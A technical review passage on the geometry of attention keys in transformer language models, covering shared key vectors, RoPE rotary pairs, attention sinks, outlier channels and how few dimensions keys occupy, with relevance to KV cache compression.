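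The values for Llama look much stronger than the "negative but small" average of Wertheimer and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because the Llama values are cosines between mean vectors, and averaging removes the residuals. If the mean holds a share $\rho_k$ of the key energy and $\rho_q$ of the query energy, and the residuals are unrelated, the typical cosine between one query and one key is about $\sqrt{\rho_k \rho_q}$ times the cosine between the means. With shares of 0.7 and 0.5, a cosine of −0.7 between means becomes about −0.4 between individual vectors. The two papers also used different texts and context lengths, and possibly different selections of heads.

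Even where the clusters are not opposed, the nearest-neighbour picture has a problem, because a query may match the right token while being nearly orthogonal to its key. Chen and colleagues report that, excluding the first token, cosines between individual queries and keys stay in a small interval around zero, even for the most similar pairs.

### Where the shared vector comes from

The mean of a linear map's outputs is the map applied to the mean input. If $\bar x$ is the mean of the vectors that enter the key projection and $b_K$ is a bias, which some models add, then

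$$c = W_K \bar x + b_K .$$

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) uses this equation to connect the keys to anisotropy, a known tendency of the vectors inside transformers to share a direction. Because of it, even two unrelated tokens tend to have a clearly positive cosine similarity. Earlier work attributed anisotropy to rare words, whose vectors training pushes in a common direction. Godey et al. also found it in models that read characters or bytes, which have no rare words in this sense, and in every layer of the speech models they tested. Most of the convolutional image networks they tested did not have it.

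Godey and colleagues tested how a shared direction affects attention in an untrained layer with the design of BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. They added the same vector to every input and increased the vector's length. The queries and keys grew longer, the attention scores moved away from zero, and the attention weights became more concentrated on a few tokens. A large $\bar x$ can thus produce a large $c$ even when the layer's parameters are random.

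In trained models the weights can amplify the effect. Suppose that $W_K$ has one dominant singular value $\sigma$, with input direction $v$ and output direction $u$. Then

$$W_K x \approx \sigma\,(v \cdot x)\,u .$$

If $v \cdot x$ is nearly the same for every token, all the keys are nearly the same multiple of $u$. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) describes this case in the first layer of language models, where the token embeddings lie roughly on a cone around the dominant input direction. The paper studies heads that attend to tokens at a fixed distance, a pattern that appears as a diagonal line in a plot of attention weights. In these heads, the pre-RoPE queries, keys, or both are approximately rank one. This doesn't establish that $c$ has the same origin in other heads or deeper layers.

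#### Models with a key bias

If a model has a key bias, part of $c$ is stored directly in the weights. Qwen2.5 has biases in its query, key and value projections, while Llama has none. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found very large key biases in Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, with entries of up to 402 in absolute value in the smaller model. Reasoning models that DeepSeek built from these two models inherited the biases and had extreme outlier channels in their key caches. Quantization with per-token scales badly damaged the reasoning models, and per-channel scales worked much better, as expected for a constant offset.

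The bias is a known weight, so it can be removed without any sample text. *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* subtracts it from Qwen2.5 keys before rounding and adds it back when the model reads the cache. This leaves the other part of $c$, $W_K \bar x$, in the keys. Keys can share a large vector even without a bias, as they do in Llama-3.2-3B.

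#### Models that normalize keys

Qwen3 dropped the key bias and normalizes each key instead, as Gemma 3 does. This doesn't remove the shared vector, because RMSNorm changes only a key's length, so keys that all pointed in the same direction still do. The learned gain that follows can even strengthen the shared part, if it enlarges the channels where $c$ is large. Three of the four models measured in *CarrierKV* normalize their keys, and $c$ still holds at least 61% of the energy in each.

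*OScaR* found unusually short sink keys in Qwen-3-8B even though the model normalizes its keys. The gain is applied after RMSNorm, so a key with most of its magnitude in low-gain channels ends up short.

It is less clear whether normalization affects the opposition between queries and keys. The three models that Wertheimer and colleagues analysed don't normalize their keys, while Qwen3 8B, the exception in the table above, does. But the models differ in many other ways, so this is only a hint.

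#### Drift during training

Godey and colleagues also tracked the mean query and mean key of each head through the training of MultiBERT, a version of BERT with published checkpoints from many stages of training. They computed the means at each checkpoint on 128 samples of Wikipedia text. The two means increasingly moved along a common axis, in similar directions in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last layers. The movement began within the first few checkpoints in one head whose means drifted in similar directions, but only after 8% of training in another head whose means drifted in opposite directions.

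Over the same period, dot products grew in magnitude and attention became more concentrated. The paper suggests that training favours concentrated attention and that the drift helps to produce it. However, MultiBERT has no RoPE, so $q \cdot c$ is equal for all keys and cancels, and its growth alone can't concentrate attention. The drift could still help if keys differ in how far they extend along the common axis, because a longer mean query would magnify those differences. The timing doesn't show whether the drift causes the concentration or results from it, and the experiment covers only one training run of an older kind of model.

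A theoretical argument by Chen and colleagues suggests a possible advantage of opposed means. Suppose the cosine between a query and a key can't exceed some small value $b$. If unrelated pairs have a cosine of zero, a match can stand out by at most $b$. Shifting the keys one way along an axis and the queries the other way lowers the cosine of unrelated pairs to a negative value $a$, so a match can stand out by up to $b - a$. Chen and colleagues use this construction to prove how many tokens a compressed cache must keep in the worst case. They list the origin of the geometry in trained models as an open problem and don't claim that training produces it because of this advantage.

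### What RoPE does to the constant

Before RoPE, $c$ is the same at every position. After RoPE, the cached key at position $t$ is $R_t c + R_t r_t$, so the first term rotates with position. Rotation doesn't change its length, so it still accounts for the same share of the energy, but it is no longer a single vector that could be subtracted from every key.

*CarrierKV* divides $R_t c$ into a static part, which is its mean over the context, and a rotating part, which is what remains. How much of a rotary pair is static depends on how far the pair turns. If it turns through a total angle $\varphi$ over the context, the static share of its energy is about

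$$\left( \frac{\sin(\varphi/2)}{\varphi/2} \right)^2 .$$

For example, a pair that needs 32,768 tokens for a full circle has turned 45 degrees after 4,096 tokens, and 95% of its share of $c$ is static. After 32,768 tokens, its positions are spread evenly around the circle, so their mean is zero and no static part remains.

This is why the rotating part grows with the length of the text. In Qwen3-4B it rises from 13% of the key energy at 4K tokens to 22% at 32K. Since $c$ holds between 61% and 73% of the key energy in total, about a fifth of its energy rotates at 4K and about a third at 32K. The other two thirds are still static at 32K, so most of the energy in $c$ must be in pairs that rotate very slowly.

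Wertheimer and colleagues prove what happens in the limit. If all keys are multiples of a single vector, they have rank one before RoPE. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them, and as the text grows, RoPE raises it from 1 to

$$\frac{2}{\max_m \alpha_m^2} ,$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the length of the part of the vector in rotary pair $m$, for a vector of length 1. The result is 2 if one pair holds everything and $d$ if all pairs hold equal parts. Models within their training length are far from this limit. In Llama 3, the largest singular value declined smoothly as the text grew and fell more steeply only beyond the 8K tokens of its training length. Up to that point, RoPE loosened the clusters but pushed queries and keys further apart. Beyond it, the clusters began to overlap.

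### Comparing the content of cached keys

The shared vector can make cached keys look similar even when their residuals are unrelated, which is a problem when comparing keys to, for example, merge tokens with similar content. Suppose $c = (3, 0, 0)$ and two tokens have residuals $(0, 2, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 2)$. The residuals are orthogonal, so the tokens share only $c$. Their keys are $(3, 2, 0)$ and $(3, 0, 2)$, with a dot product of 9 and squared lengths of 13. Their cosine similarity is therefore $9/13 \approx 0.69$, which is the fraction of each key's squared length that comes from $c$.

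In general, if $c$ holds a share $\rho$ of the energy and two residuals have equal length and are orthogonal to $c$, then

$$\cos(k_1, k_2) = \rho + (1 - \rho)\cos(r_1, r_2) .$$

With $\rho = 0.7$, two keys with orthogonal residuals have a cosine of 0.7, and two with exactly opposite residuals still have 0.4. A cosine threshold of 0.8 accepts any pair whose residuals have a cosine above one third. Real residuals are not all orthogonal to $c$, so individual pairs scatter around these values, but the average dot product over all pairs in a long text is $\lVert c \rVert^2$ regardless of the residuals. High similarity between keys is therefore weak evidence of similar content unless $c$ is subtracted first.

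The subtraction has to happen before RoPE. In post-RoPE keys, $c$ contributes $c^\top R_{j-i}\, c$ to the dot product of two keys, which depends on their distance, so tokens can look alike just because they are close together. Subtracting the mean of the post-RoPE keys removes only the static part. In Qwen3-4B at 32K tokens, this would leave the rotating part, which holds 22% of the energy, alongside residuals that hold 27% to 39%, so 36% to 45% of the remaining energy would still reflect position rather than content.

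One can still remove the shared vector from a cache of post-RoPE keys. Each key's position determines its rotation, so one can undo the rotation exactly, average the resulting keys, excluding the first token's, and subtract that mean from every key.

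## Why the large channels sit at slow rotary frequencies

In Qwen3-4B, most of the shared key vector's energy is in rotary pairs that barely turn. *RoSA* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning, also observes that slow pairs often have stronger and denser activations than fast ones. *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) attributes this to the way a slow pair's score changes with distance.

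The main example is Phi-1, a small Microsoft model trained to write code. Each of its heads has 64 channels, but RoPE rotates only 32 of them, in 16 pairs. A plot of the largest query and key entries in every layer shows two bands of very large values, at two channels that form one rotary pair. The bands lie in the rotated half of the head, even though the unrotated half would be a natural place for information unrelated to position.

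### The score from one rotary pair

Let $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ be the parts of the mean pre-RoPE query and the mean pre-RoPE key that fall in one rotary pair, so each is a vector with two entries. Let $\varphi$ be the counterclockwise angle from $\bar q$ to $\bar k$. If the query stands $p$ tokens after the key, RoPE turns the query counterclockwise by $\theta p$ more than the key. The angle that remains between them is $\varphi - \theta p$, and the pair contributes

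$$s(p) = \lVert \bar q \rVert \, \lVert \bar k \rVert \cos(\varphi - \theta p)$$

to the dot product. (Jonasson prints $\varphi + \theta p$, which is correct if the angle runs from the key to the query. The bounds below need the minus sign.) Dividing by $\sqrt d$ gives the contribution to the attention score.

This formula replaces thousands of queries and keys with two averages. It works best for the pairs that matter most here, because in Phi-1 the angles of individual tokens scatter less around a pair's mean vector when that vector is longer. The exceptions are a few tokens whose keys lie far from the mean, and these are often attention sinks.

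In the fastest pair, $\theta$ is 1 and the cosine repeats about every six tokens, so it has nearly the same value for a token 3 positions back as for one 47 positions back. A slow pair covers only part of a cycle within the context, so its contribution can differ between near and distant tokens without repeating.

### Pairs that stay below their starting value

Jonasson calls a pair a rotary offset feature if $s(p) < s(0)$ at every distance $p$ from 1 up to the context length $p_{\max}$. Such a pair lowers the score of every earlier token relative to the current one.

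After a full turn, the contribution is back at its starting value. The pair therefore has to turn by less than $2\pi$ over the whole context:

$$\theta < \frac{2\pi}{p_{\max}} .$$

The contribution must also fall at first. As $p$ grows, the angle $\varphi - \theta p$ shrinks, and the cosine of a shrinking angle falls only if the angle is between $\pi$ and $2\pi$. It reaches its minimum at $\pi$ and then rises again. Since $\cos(2\pi - \varphi) = \cos\varphi$, it is back at its starting value when the angle has shrunk to $2\pi - \varphi$, after a turn of $2\varphi - 2\pi$. The total turn over the context must stay below that, so $p_{\max}\theta < 2\varphi - 2\pi$, or

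$$\varphi > \pi + \frac{p_{\max}\,\theta}{2} .$$

Phi-1 has a context of 2,048 tokens and a base of 10,000, so $\theta_m = 10{,}000^{-2m/32}$. Its six slowest pairs compare with the bounds as follows.

| Pair | Turn over 2,048 tokens (radians) | Smallest allowed $\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.48 | none |
| 11 | 3.64 | 4.96 |
| 12 | 2.05 | 4.17 |
| 13 | 1.15 | 3.72 |
| 14 | 0.65 | 3.47 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 3.32 |

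Pair 10 narrowly fails the first condition because it completes a full turn (6.28 radians) after 1,987 tokens, 61 before the end of the context. The paper gives its total rotation as 6.38 radians, which also exceeds a full turn. The measured magnitudes change at the same place, with the largest mean vectors much longer in pairs 11 to 15 than in pair 10. The two bands in the plot belong to pair 12.

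In one head that the paper examines, pair 12 contributes about −35 to the dot product at distance zero. If its angle is 4.2, just above the bound, the contribution falls to about −71 after 1,058 tokens, then rises to −39 by the end of the context. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ turns the drop of 36 into 4.5 points of attention score, enough to cut a token's weight by a factor of about 90.

This head attends mostly to the current token and the two before it. Leaving out pair 12 makes almost no difference over the nearest 50 tokens, because the pair rotates so little over that distance that it adds nearly the same amount to each token's score, which cancels in the softmax. Further back, the other pairs sometimes add up to nearly the same total as they do close by. Pair 12 lowers the scores of those distant tokens, and without it the head would attend to some of them.

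The number of pairs that meet the frequency bound depends on the base as well as the context length. In a head of 128 channels with a context of 32,768 tokens, only the 4 slowest of the 64 pairs meet it at a base of 10,000. At a base of one million, which *WavePrune* (2026) gives for Qwen3, 24 pairs do.

### How well the bounds predict the large pairs

To test the bounds on whole models, Jonasson counted a pair as an outlier if the mean key in that pair was longer than a threshold of 6, 9 or 12, and then computed what share of the outliers met each bound. These are the results at the lowest threshold:

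| Model | Pairs slow enough | Outlier pairs | Outliers that meet the frequency bound | Outliers that also meet the angle bound | The same, with 0.1 radian of slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 31% | 634 | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 28% | 1,242 | 95% | 72% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 28% | 640 | 92% | 66% | 84% |

If outliers were spread at random over pairs and angles, about 30% would meet the first bound and 10% would meet both. At the threshold of 9, which selects only the largest pairs, at least 99% of outliers in every model meet the frequency bound.

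The angle bound is looser. Of the outliers longer than 9, 79% meet it in Llama-2-7B and 68% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Allowing a slack of 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) raises both figures to 94%, so many outliers lie just below the bound. These pairs rise back to their starting value slightly before the end of the context, which affects only the few tokens almost a full context apart.

The DeepSeek figures rest on 40 distinct outliers rather than 640, because the model's 16 query heads share one rotary key per layer and the count includes that key once for each head. At the usual base of 10,000, even the model's slowest pair would complete more than three turns over its configured context of 163,840 tokens, so the 28% presumably reflects the slower frequencies that the model uses to handle long texts.

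The bounds narrow down where large pairs can be, but most slow pairs are not large. About 16% of the pairs that meet the frequency bound are outliers in Phi-1, and about 6% in Llama-2-7B. The bounds also don't cover large pairs that complete full cycles. Phi-1 has some in pair 0, the fastest, where the longest mean keys are at an angle of about 1 radian to the mean query. This pair turns by 1 radian per token, so its contribution peaks at a distance of one token, which helps a head attend to the previous token. One faster pair in DeepSeek-V2-Lite is also nearly as large as the outliers.

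Barbero and colleagues had already noticed that Gemma uses slow pairs heavily, but they explain it differently. A slow pair hardly rotates, so a head can use it to match content at any distance. The two explanations are compatible because they concern different parts of the key. The mean vector is the same for every token, so only the variation around it can carry content. Jonasson's measure of size uses only the mean, so it doesn't capture how much content the same pairs carry.

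### How one slow pair produces an attention sink

The same head of Phi-1 has two attention sinks in a text of over 800 tokens: the marker at the start and the first line break, at position 204. In pair 12, the mean key points away from the mean query at every distance in the context. The keys of the two sinks lie close to the origin, on the same side as the queries, and these are the only two tokens for which the pair adds a positive amount to the attention score.

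For an ordinary nearby token, the contribution of −35 lowers the score by 4.4. A sink whose contribution is near zero or slightly positive avoids that loss, so this pair alone raises its attention weight relative to each such token by a factor of about 80. The softmax weights must sum to 1, so when no other token matches the query well, most of the weight goes to the sinks.

Only a slow pair can do this at every distance. A contribution is positive when the angle between query and key is less than a quarter turn in either direction, so to keep a sink's contribution positive throughout the context, the pair must rotate by less than half a turn (3.14 radians) over the context. The same limit applies to keeping an ordinary key's contribution negative. In Phi-1, pair 11 rotates by 3.64 radians and pair 12 by 2.05, so pair 12 is the fastest that qualifies, which may help to explain why the bands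 appear there.

Wertheimer and colleagues found a similar arrangement for whole keys, but here it occurs inside a single pair, and the sink keys point slightly towards the queries. The opposed clusters of queries and keys may also explain why a head doesn't attend to the current token by default. Aligning every token's query with its own key is difficult because the two lie in different clusters, whereas placing one key near the origin is easy.

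The mechanism depends on the length of the text. In the example with an angle of 4.2, an ordinary key's contribution from pair 12 rises above its starting value beyond a distance of about 2,120 tokens and becomes positive beyond about 2,630. Both distances are just past the context length of 2,048. The sinks then lose their advantage in this pair. Wertheimer and colleagues attribute the failure of RoPE models on overlong inputs to this loss, because attention that should go to the sink by default goes to ordinary tokens instead. Earlier work on long texts had derived the same frequency bound as Jonasson for a related reason, namely that a pair that never completes a turn during training reaches new angles on longer inputs.

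### Adding up the pairs

A head's score combines all its pairs. If every query and key equalled its mean, the dot product at distance $p$ would be

$$S(p) = \sum_{m} A_m \cos(\varphi_m - \theta_m p), \qquad A_m = \lVert \bar q_m \rVert \, \lVert \bar k_m \rVert ,$$

where $m$ runs over the rotary pairs. It would depend only on distance. Take three pairs that turn by 1, 0.1 and 0.01 radians per token, with $A_m = 1$ and angles chosen so that all three cosines peak at distance 3. The sum there is 3. At distance 66, the two faster pairs have both come back to almost the same angles, but the slowest has turned far enough to lower the sum to 2.79. At distance 317 the faster two have come back once more, and the slowest is half a turn away from its peak, so the sum is only 0.99. The fast pairs single out distance 3 from its neighbours, and the slow pair suppresses the repeats hundreds of tokens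 away.

*TriAttention* tests how well such a curve predicts real attention scores. For each head, it derives the curve from the mean query and mean key over sample text. It then runs the model on another text of about 10,000 tokens and, for every query, correlates the actual scores with the curve at distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This spacing keeps the many distant tokens from dominating the result. In the first head of the first layer of Qwen3-8B, the average correlation over queries is 0.72. Across all heads, it averages just above 0.5 in each of three models, from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

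The paper describes these predictions as accurate, which overstates the fit for most heads. Distance alone predicts a good part of the variation in scores in many heads, but nearly all of it in very few. Of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B, 53.5% have a correlation above 0.5, 13.0% above 0.7 and 0.8% above 0.9. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variance in a query's scores.

The queries and keys cluster tightly in most of the same heads, with 84.7% having a mean resultant length above 0.95 (it is 1 when all vectors point the same way). But a head with tight clusters can still have a nearly flat curve if most of the length of its mean vectors is in pairs that hardly turn. Small differences between tokens then cause most of the variation in the scores. GLM-4.7-Flash, which stores keys in a different compressed form, has even tighter clusters, with 96.6% of its heads above 0.95.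 Yet 51.6% of its heads have a correlation above 0.5, a slightly lower share than in Qwen3-8B, although the share above 0.7 is higher, at 23.1%.

*TriAttention* uses the mean query to decide which keys to delete from a full cache. It scores each stored key against the mean query at future distances ranging from 1 to 65,536 tokens, then adds a second term based on the key's length. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B solves 57.1% of problems with the whole cache and 42.1% when the method keeps only 2,048 tokens. Without the part of the score that depends on the mean query's direction, accuracy drops to 18.8%. This drop is good evidence that the mean query helps predict which tokens will matter later. It is weaker evidence for the distance curve, because the method uses each individual key instead of the mean key, so the score also reflects the key's content.

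The text used to compute the means hardly matters. Accuracy was 46.2% with the HTML of Google's home page and 46.7% with chat transcripts. The mean query, like the shared key vector, seems to be a property of the model.

### Heads that attend at a fixed distance

For some heads, the curve explains nearly everything. The sum $S(p)$ reaches its highest possible value, $\sum_m A_m$, at a chosen distance $K$ only if every pair with a non-zero $A_m$ peaks there. This requires $\varphi_m$ to equal $K\theta_m$ up to full turns, so the mean key must point in the direction the mean query would have after rotating by $K$ positions. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) prove this condition in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* and test whether training produces it.

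In one experiment, a model with one layer and one 64-channel head was trained to copy the token $K$ positions before the last one, in sequences of 8 to 16 random tokens. Because the tokens are random, their content doesn't indicate which one is $K$ positions back. The average attention score at each distance depends only on the mean query and mean key, so the head's preference for distance $K$ has to come from those means.

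Training produced large means. They held 69% of the key energy for $K = 1$, 82% for $K = 2$ and 80% for $K = 3$, compared with about 1.6% for keys with no shared direction. For $K = 3$, the cosine between the mean query and the mean key was −0.40 before any rotation and 0.87 after rotating the key back by three positions. $K = 1$ fits less well because the curve from the means peaked at the current token instead of the previous one. The head still attended to the previous token, and the paper attributes this to a content term that lowers a token's score with itself.

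These tiny models suggest why a shared key vector exists. A head that has to prefer certain distances regardless of the text needs its mean query and mean key to be nonzero. Shared vectors in language models have a similar relative size, but that doesn't show that they arise for the same reason.

Language models contain such heads too, visible as diagonal lines in plots of attention weights. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* searched for them in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 500 texts of 6,000 tokens. A head qualified if the token exactly $\Delta$ positions back received at least 10% of the attention weight on average, for some $\Delta$ from 0 to 4. On prompts of random tokens, most of these heads kept more than half of that average weight, and many gave the token even more than on real text, so the pattern can't depend much on meaning.

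This happens because the pre-RoPE queries, keys or both vary little across tokens in these heads. In each of the three models, the first singular direction of the queries, the keys or both holds more than 90% of the energy, averaged over these heads, and a smaller share in other heads. The vectors also vary little in length. If both queries and keys are nearly constant, $A_m$ and $\varphi_m$ are nearly the same for every pair of tokens, and the scores differ almost entirely because of RoPE. If only one is nearly constant, the content of the other can still change the scores, so the explanation is less complete for those heads.

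To find out which frequencies form the diagonal, the researchers divided the 64 rotary pairs into fast, medium and slow groups and left six pairs unrotated in one group at a time. Leaving fast pairs unrotated reduced the weight on the diagonal most. The effect was mild for medium pairs and smallest for slow ones. An unrotated pair keeps its size and loses only its change with distance. A slow pair turns so little over a few tokens that removing its rotation makes almost no difference at that range, however large its channels are. A channel's size is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps a head choose between neighbouring tokens.

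The order was the same for much fainter diagonals at distances of 500 to 5,000 tokens, which is more surprising because slow pairs might be expected to dominate there. A narrow peak requires fast pairs at any distance, and many fast cosines can also peak together at one particular large distance. Slow pairs produce only broad differences between near and far.

### How much distance counts compared with content

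In most heads, position and content both affect the scores. *CarrierKV* compares the two effects by splitting each score into a term from the shared key vector and a term from the key residual. Over the 1,152 query heads of Qwen3-4B, the shared-vector term varies with distance by a median of 2.8 times the spread of the residual term. In 95% of heads, the shared-vector term favors keys 1 to 8 tokens away by more than 0.5 points, which multiplies their attention weight by at least 1.6.

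Content can still often decide where attention goes, even with a ratio of 2.8. The ratio compares how much the shared vector's term varies over all distances with the spread of the content term, but two tokens at similar distances receive nearly the same contribution from slow pairs. Their content terms can easily differ by more than that contribution does. The shared vector's term matters most when a nearby token competes with one thousands of positions back.

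*CarrierKV* shows that even the slowest pairs affect how tokens compete in the softmax. The method subtracts the shared vector from every stored key and adds its exact contribution back to each score. On 32,000-token passages from books, the compressed cache raises perplexity by 0.199. Leaving the nine slowest pairs out of the contribution that is added back raises that increase to 0.456. A constant contribution would have cancelled in the softmax, so the extra perplexity comes from how these pairs' contribution changes with distance. Yet at Qwen3's rotary base of one million, the fastest of the nine turns by only 13 degrees over 32,768 tokens.

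This may explain why slow channels are large. A turn of 13 degrees changes a pair's contribution by at most 0.23 times the product of the query's and the key's lengths in that pair. To change the attention score by 1 in a head of 128 channels, that product must be at least 49, for example with both lengths equal to 7. A pair that turns half a circle needs a product of just under 6, or lengths of about 2.4. If a head uses its slowest pairs to separate near tokens from distant ones, the channels in those pairs have to be large.

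## How few dimensions keys occupy

A head can have large channels and a large shared key vector and still need all its dimensions if its key residuals vary equally in every direction. In 2024, Singhania and colleagues tested for this in 11 models by measuring the rank at 90% variance, before and after RoPE, on three collections of English text (Wikipedia articles, web pages and books). The models included TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), Llama-2 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and two larger Mixtral models.

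In models with 128 channels per head, the rank of the keys averaged about 80. This is a modest reduction from the 116 components that would be needed if keys varied equally in all directions. In the heads that the paper plots, the first few components hold much more variance than the later ones. Queries had similarly low ranks in the two models checked, while values came close to full rank.

Each layer's rank was nearly the same on all three collections. Equal ranks don't prove that the directions are the same, but the directions also seem to depend mostly on the model rather than the collection, because projections fitted to one collection worked about as well as those fitted to another when the method used them to pick tokens for attention.

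Ranks varied more within a model. In most models, the first layers had much lower ranks than the later ones, especially before RoPE. In Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, every layer had some high-rank heads, even where the median rank was low. Singhania and colleagues suggest that these heads may be more important and use more complex information, but a high rank alone can't show that, because variation in the keys that doesn't affect any query's attention scores would also raise the rank.

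### What "low-rank" means here

Every head uses all 128 directions, so "low-rank" only means that some directions hold much more energy than others. In layer 15 of Mistral-7B, Krishnan and Schulz fitted one set of 128 channel directions to all eight key heads together. The largest singular value was only 28 times the smallest. The weakest direction held about 0.014% of the energy, compared with the 0.78% it would hold if all directions had equal shares.

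The number of directions needed depends on the acceptable error. In the Mistral layer, limiting the error to 20%, which means keeping 96% of the energy, required 69 of the 128 directions. Limiting it to 10% required 100, so the keys hardly look low-rank at that threshold.

These numbers seem to conflict with the earlier study, where about 80 directions held only 90% of the variance. In Mistral, 69 directions held 96% of the energy, even though eight heads shared them. The two studies treat the mean differently, which likely explains much of the gap.

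### Why centring matters

Suppose the shared key vector holds a share $\rho$ of the energy and an approximation keeps it exactly. If the approximation also keeps a share $f$ of the variance around the mean, it keeps a total share $\eta$ of the energy:

$$\eta = \rho + (1-\rho) f .$$

When the mean accounts for 70% of the energy ($\rho = 0.7$), which is within the range *CarrierKV* measured, reaching 90% of the energy takes only two thirds of the remaining variance. Keeping 90% of that variance leaves out just 3% of the energy, for a relative error of 17%.

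A large mean can make keys look low-rank even if they have no other structure. If the residuals varied equally in all 128 directions and $\rho$ were 0.7, 86 directions would capture 90% of the keys' energy. One direction would hold the mean and the other 85 would be arbitrary. After centring, the same keys would need 116 components. A rank of 80 is therefore much stronger evidence of structure in the residuals if the study subtracts the mean.

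Singhania and colleagues subtract the mean from the keys, but *KV-CoRE*, by Chen and colleagues, does not. Krishnan and Schulz decompose the keys directly and describe no centring step.

With $\rho = 0.7$, an error of 20% corresponds to keeping 87% of the variance, so Mistral's 69 directions at that error roughly match the earlier average of 80 directions at 90% of the variance. The comparison is only rough because *CarrierKV* didn't measure Mistral and directions shared by eight heads have to cover eight different means.

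When each head has its own directions, it needs fewer of them. Krishnan and Schulz also approximated every Mistral head separately, on passages of 1,024 tokens. Storing $r$ directions for a head takes $r(1{,}024 + 128)$ numbers instead of $1{,}024 \times 128$. Assuming that keys and values get equal shares of the storage, the results for keys were:

| Storage relative to the original | Directions per head | Average key error |
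|---|---|---|
| One half | 57 | 13.9% |
| One third | 38 | 19.9% |
| One quarter | 28 | 24.2% |

The directions were chosen to fit this same passage as well as possible, so these counts are probably too low for new text. A thousand tokens on one subject may also vary in fewer ways than a whole collection, which could explain why the counts are well below 80 even after allowing for the mean.

### Effective rank in newer models

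Chen and colleagues measured the normalized effective rank of each layer's pre-RoPE keys, with all heads joined, in seven models, including two from the Qwen3 family. The table gives the range of the layer averages for five English datasets and for questions in 14 other languages.

| Model | English datasets | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.42–0.43 | 0.34–0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44–0.45 | 0.35–0.40 |
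| Mistral-7B | 0.42–0.45 | 0.34–0.39 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.38–0.41 | 0.29–0.35 |
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 0.59–0.61 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.32–0.36 | 0.27–0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.02–0.27 | 0.05–0.12 |

The mean has less influence on normalized effective rank, which uses singular values without squaring them. If a mean with 70% of the energy were the only structure in a layer with 1,024 key dimensions, the normalized effective rank would still be 0.88. Both Qwen3 models and Mistral have 1,024 key dimensions, but their values are about half as high, so in these models too, the residuals must favour some directions over others.

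The English datasets cover general instructions, medicine, programming and function calling. The subject makes little difference in the first six models, but Llama-2-7B's values differ by a factor of more than ten between datasets. Its printed averages also don't match the rows above them, so its results are best set aside.

The lower values for other languages are harder to interpret because the kind of text changes along with the language. The English datasets consist mostly of instructions, while the data for other languages come from a benchmark of questions about documents. Within that benchmark, Arabic and Finnish have among the lowest values in most models. Chen and colleagues suggest that models saw too little text in some languages to develop varied representations for them. A smaller or more repetitive set of questions could also lower the values.

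The two Gemma models show how the size of the key space affects normalized rank. The 2B model has one key head of 256 channels per layer, and the 7B model has 16 such heads. The larger model uses a smaller fraction of its key dimensions, but that is still more than a thousand directions per layer, compared with about 150 in the smaller one. A model can therefore have a low normalized rank because its key space is large, even if its keys vary in many directions.

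In Qwen3-4B, the middle layers have higher effective ranks than the early and late layers. The order of the layers by effective rank stays much the same across datasets, which again suggests that the weights cause part of the pattern. Krishnan and Schulz found that the largest singular value of $W_K$ in Mistral is about 36 times the smallest, so even inputs that varied equally in all directions would produce keys that vary more in some directions than in others.

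### Fewer directions don't make the rest useless

Chen and colleagues also tested whether effective rank predicts how much performance drops when dimensions are removed. They reduced the keys and values of Qwen3-4B to various ranks and measured the relative rise in perplexity on each dataset. The correlation between effective rank and this rise was 0.88 for values and 0.64 for keys. Effective rank is therefore only a rough guide for keys, since it leaves more than half of the variation between datasets unexplained.

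A low rank also doesn't show that a head would have worked as well if it had been trained with fewer channels. In *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B from scratch and compared their perplexity on held-out text. The standard model, with 128 channels per query and key, reached 4.66. Halving the number of channels raised this to 6.03, and a version with a PCA-based low-rank projection reached 5.50.

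Setting all but the 16 largest of the 128 entries in each query and key to zero did much less harm, raising perplexity only to 4.81. The 16 channels kept could differ from token to token, so the keys of different tokens could lie in different small sets of directions, even though all the keys together needed many more.

Rank measures how well one fixed set of directions fits all tokens, so a set of keys can have high rank even when each key is simple. Suppose each key has a single non-zero entry of 1, which falls in each of the 128 channels equally often. One channel number is enough to describe any key, but the uncentred spectrum is flat, and PCA would find almost no dimensions to remove.

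The experiment used a small model, and the narrower version had narrower queries as well as narrower keys. It shows that training benefited from the extra width, but not which directions matter in an existing model.

### Whether heads and layers share directions

All heads in a layer read the same input vectors, but whether their keys overlap depends on how overlap is defined. Suppose one head gives token $t$ the key $a_t u$ and another gives it $a_t w$, where $a_t$ is a number that depends on the token, and $u$ and $w$ are orthogonal unit vectors. No multiple of the first head's keys approximates the second's. However, concatenating the two keys gives $a_t(u, w)$, so a single number per token is enough to reconstruct both.

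Krishnan and Schulz tested for a stricter kind of overlap, in which some heads' key matrices are nearly linear combinations of the others. They flattened each head's key matrix into one long vector and computed the singular values of the matrix formed by these vectors. Overlap of this kind would make a few of the singular values small. In layer 15 of Mistral, the largest of the eight was only 1.4 times the smallest. Removing the weakest direction would cause an error of at least 28%, close to the 35% expected if all eight singular values were equal.

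Stacking four neighbouring layers gave the same result. In Mistral, removing one of the four layer directions causes an error of at least 46% on average across the groups of layers, compared with 50% for a flat spectrum. These are lower limits for any method that approximates the keys with fewer head or layer directions, so a better algorithm couldn't go below them.

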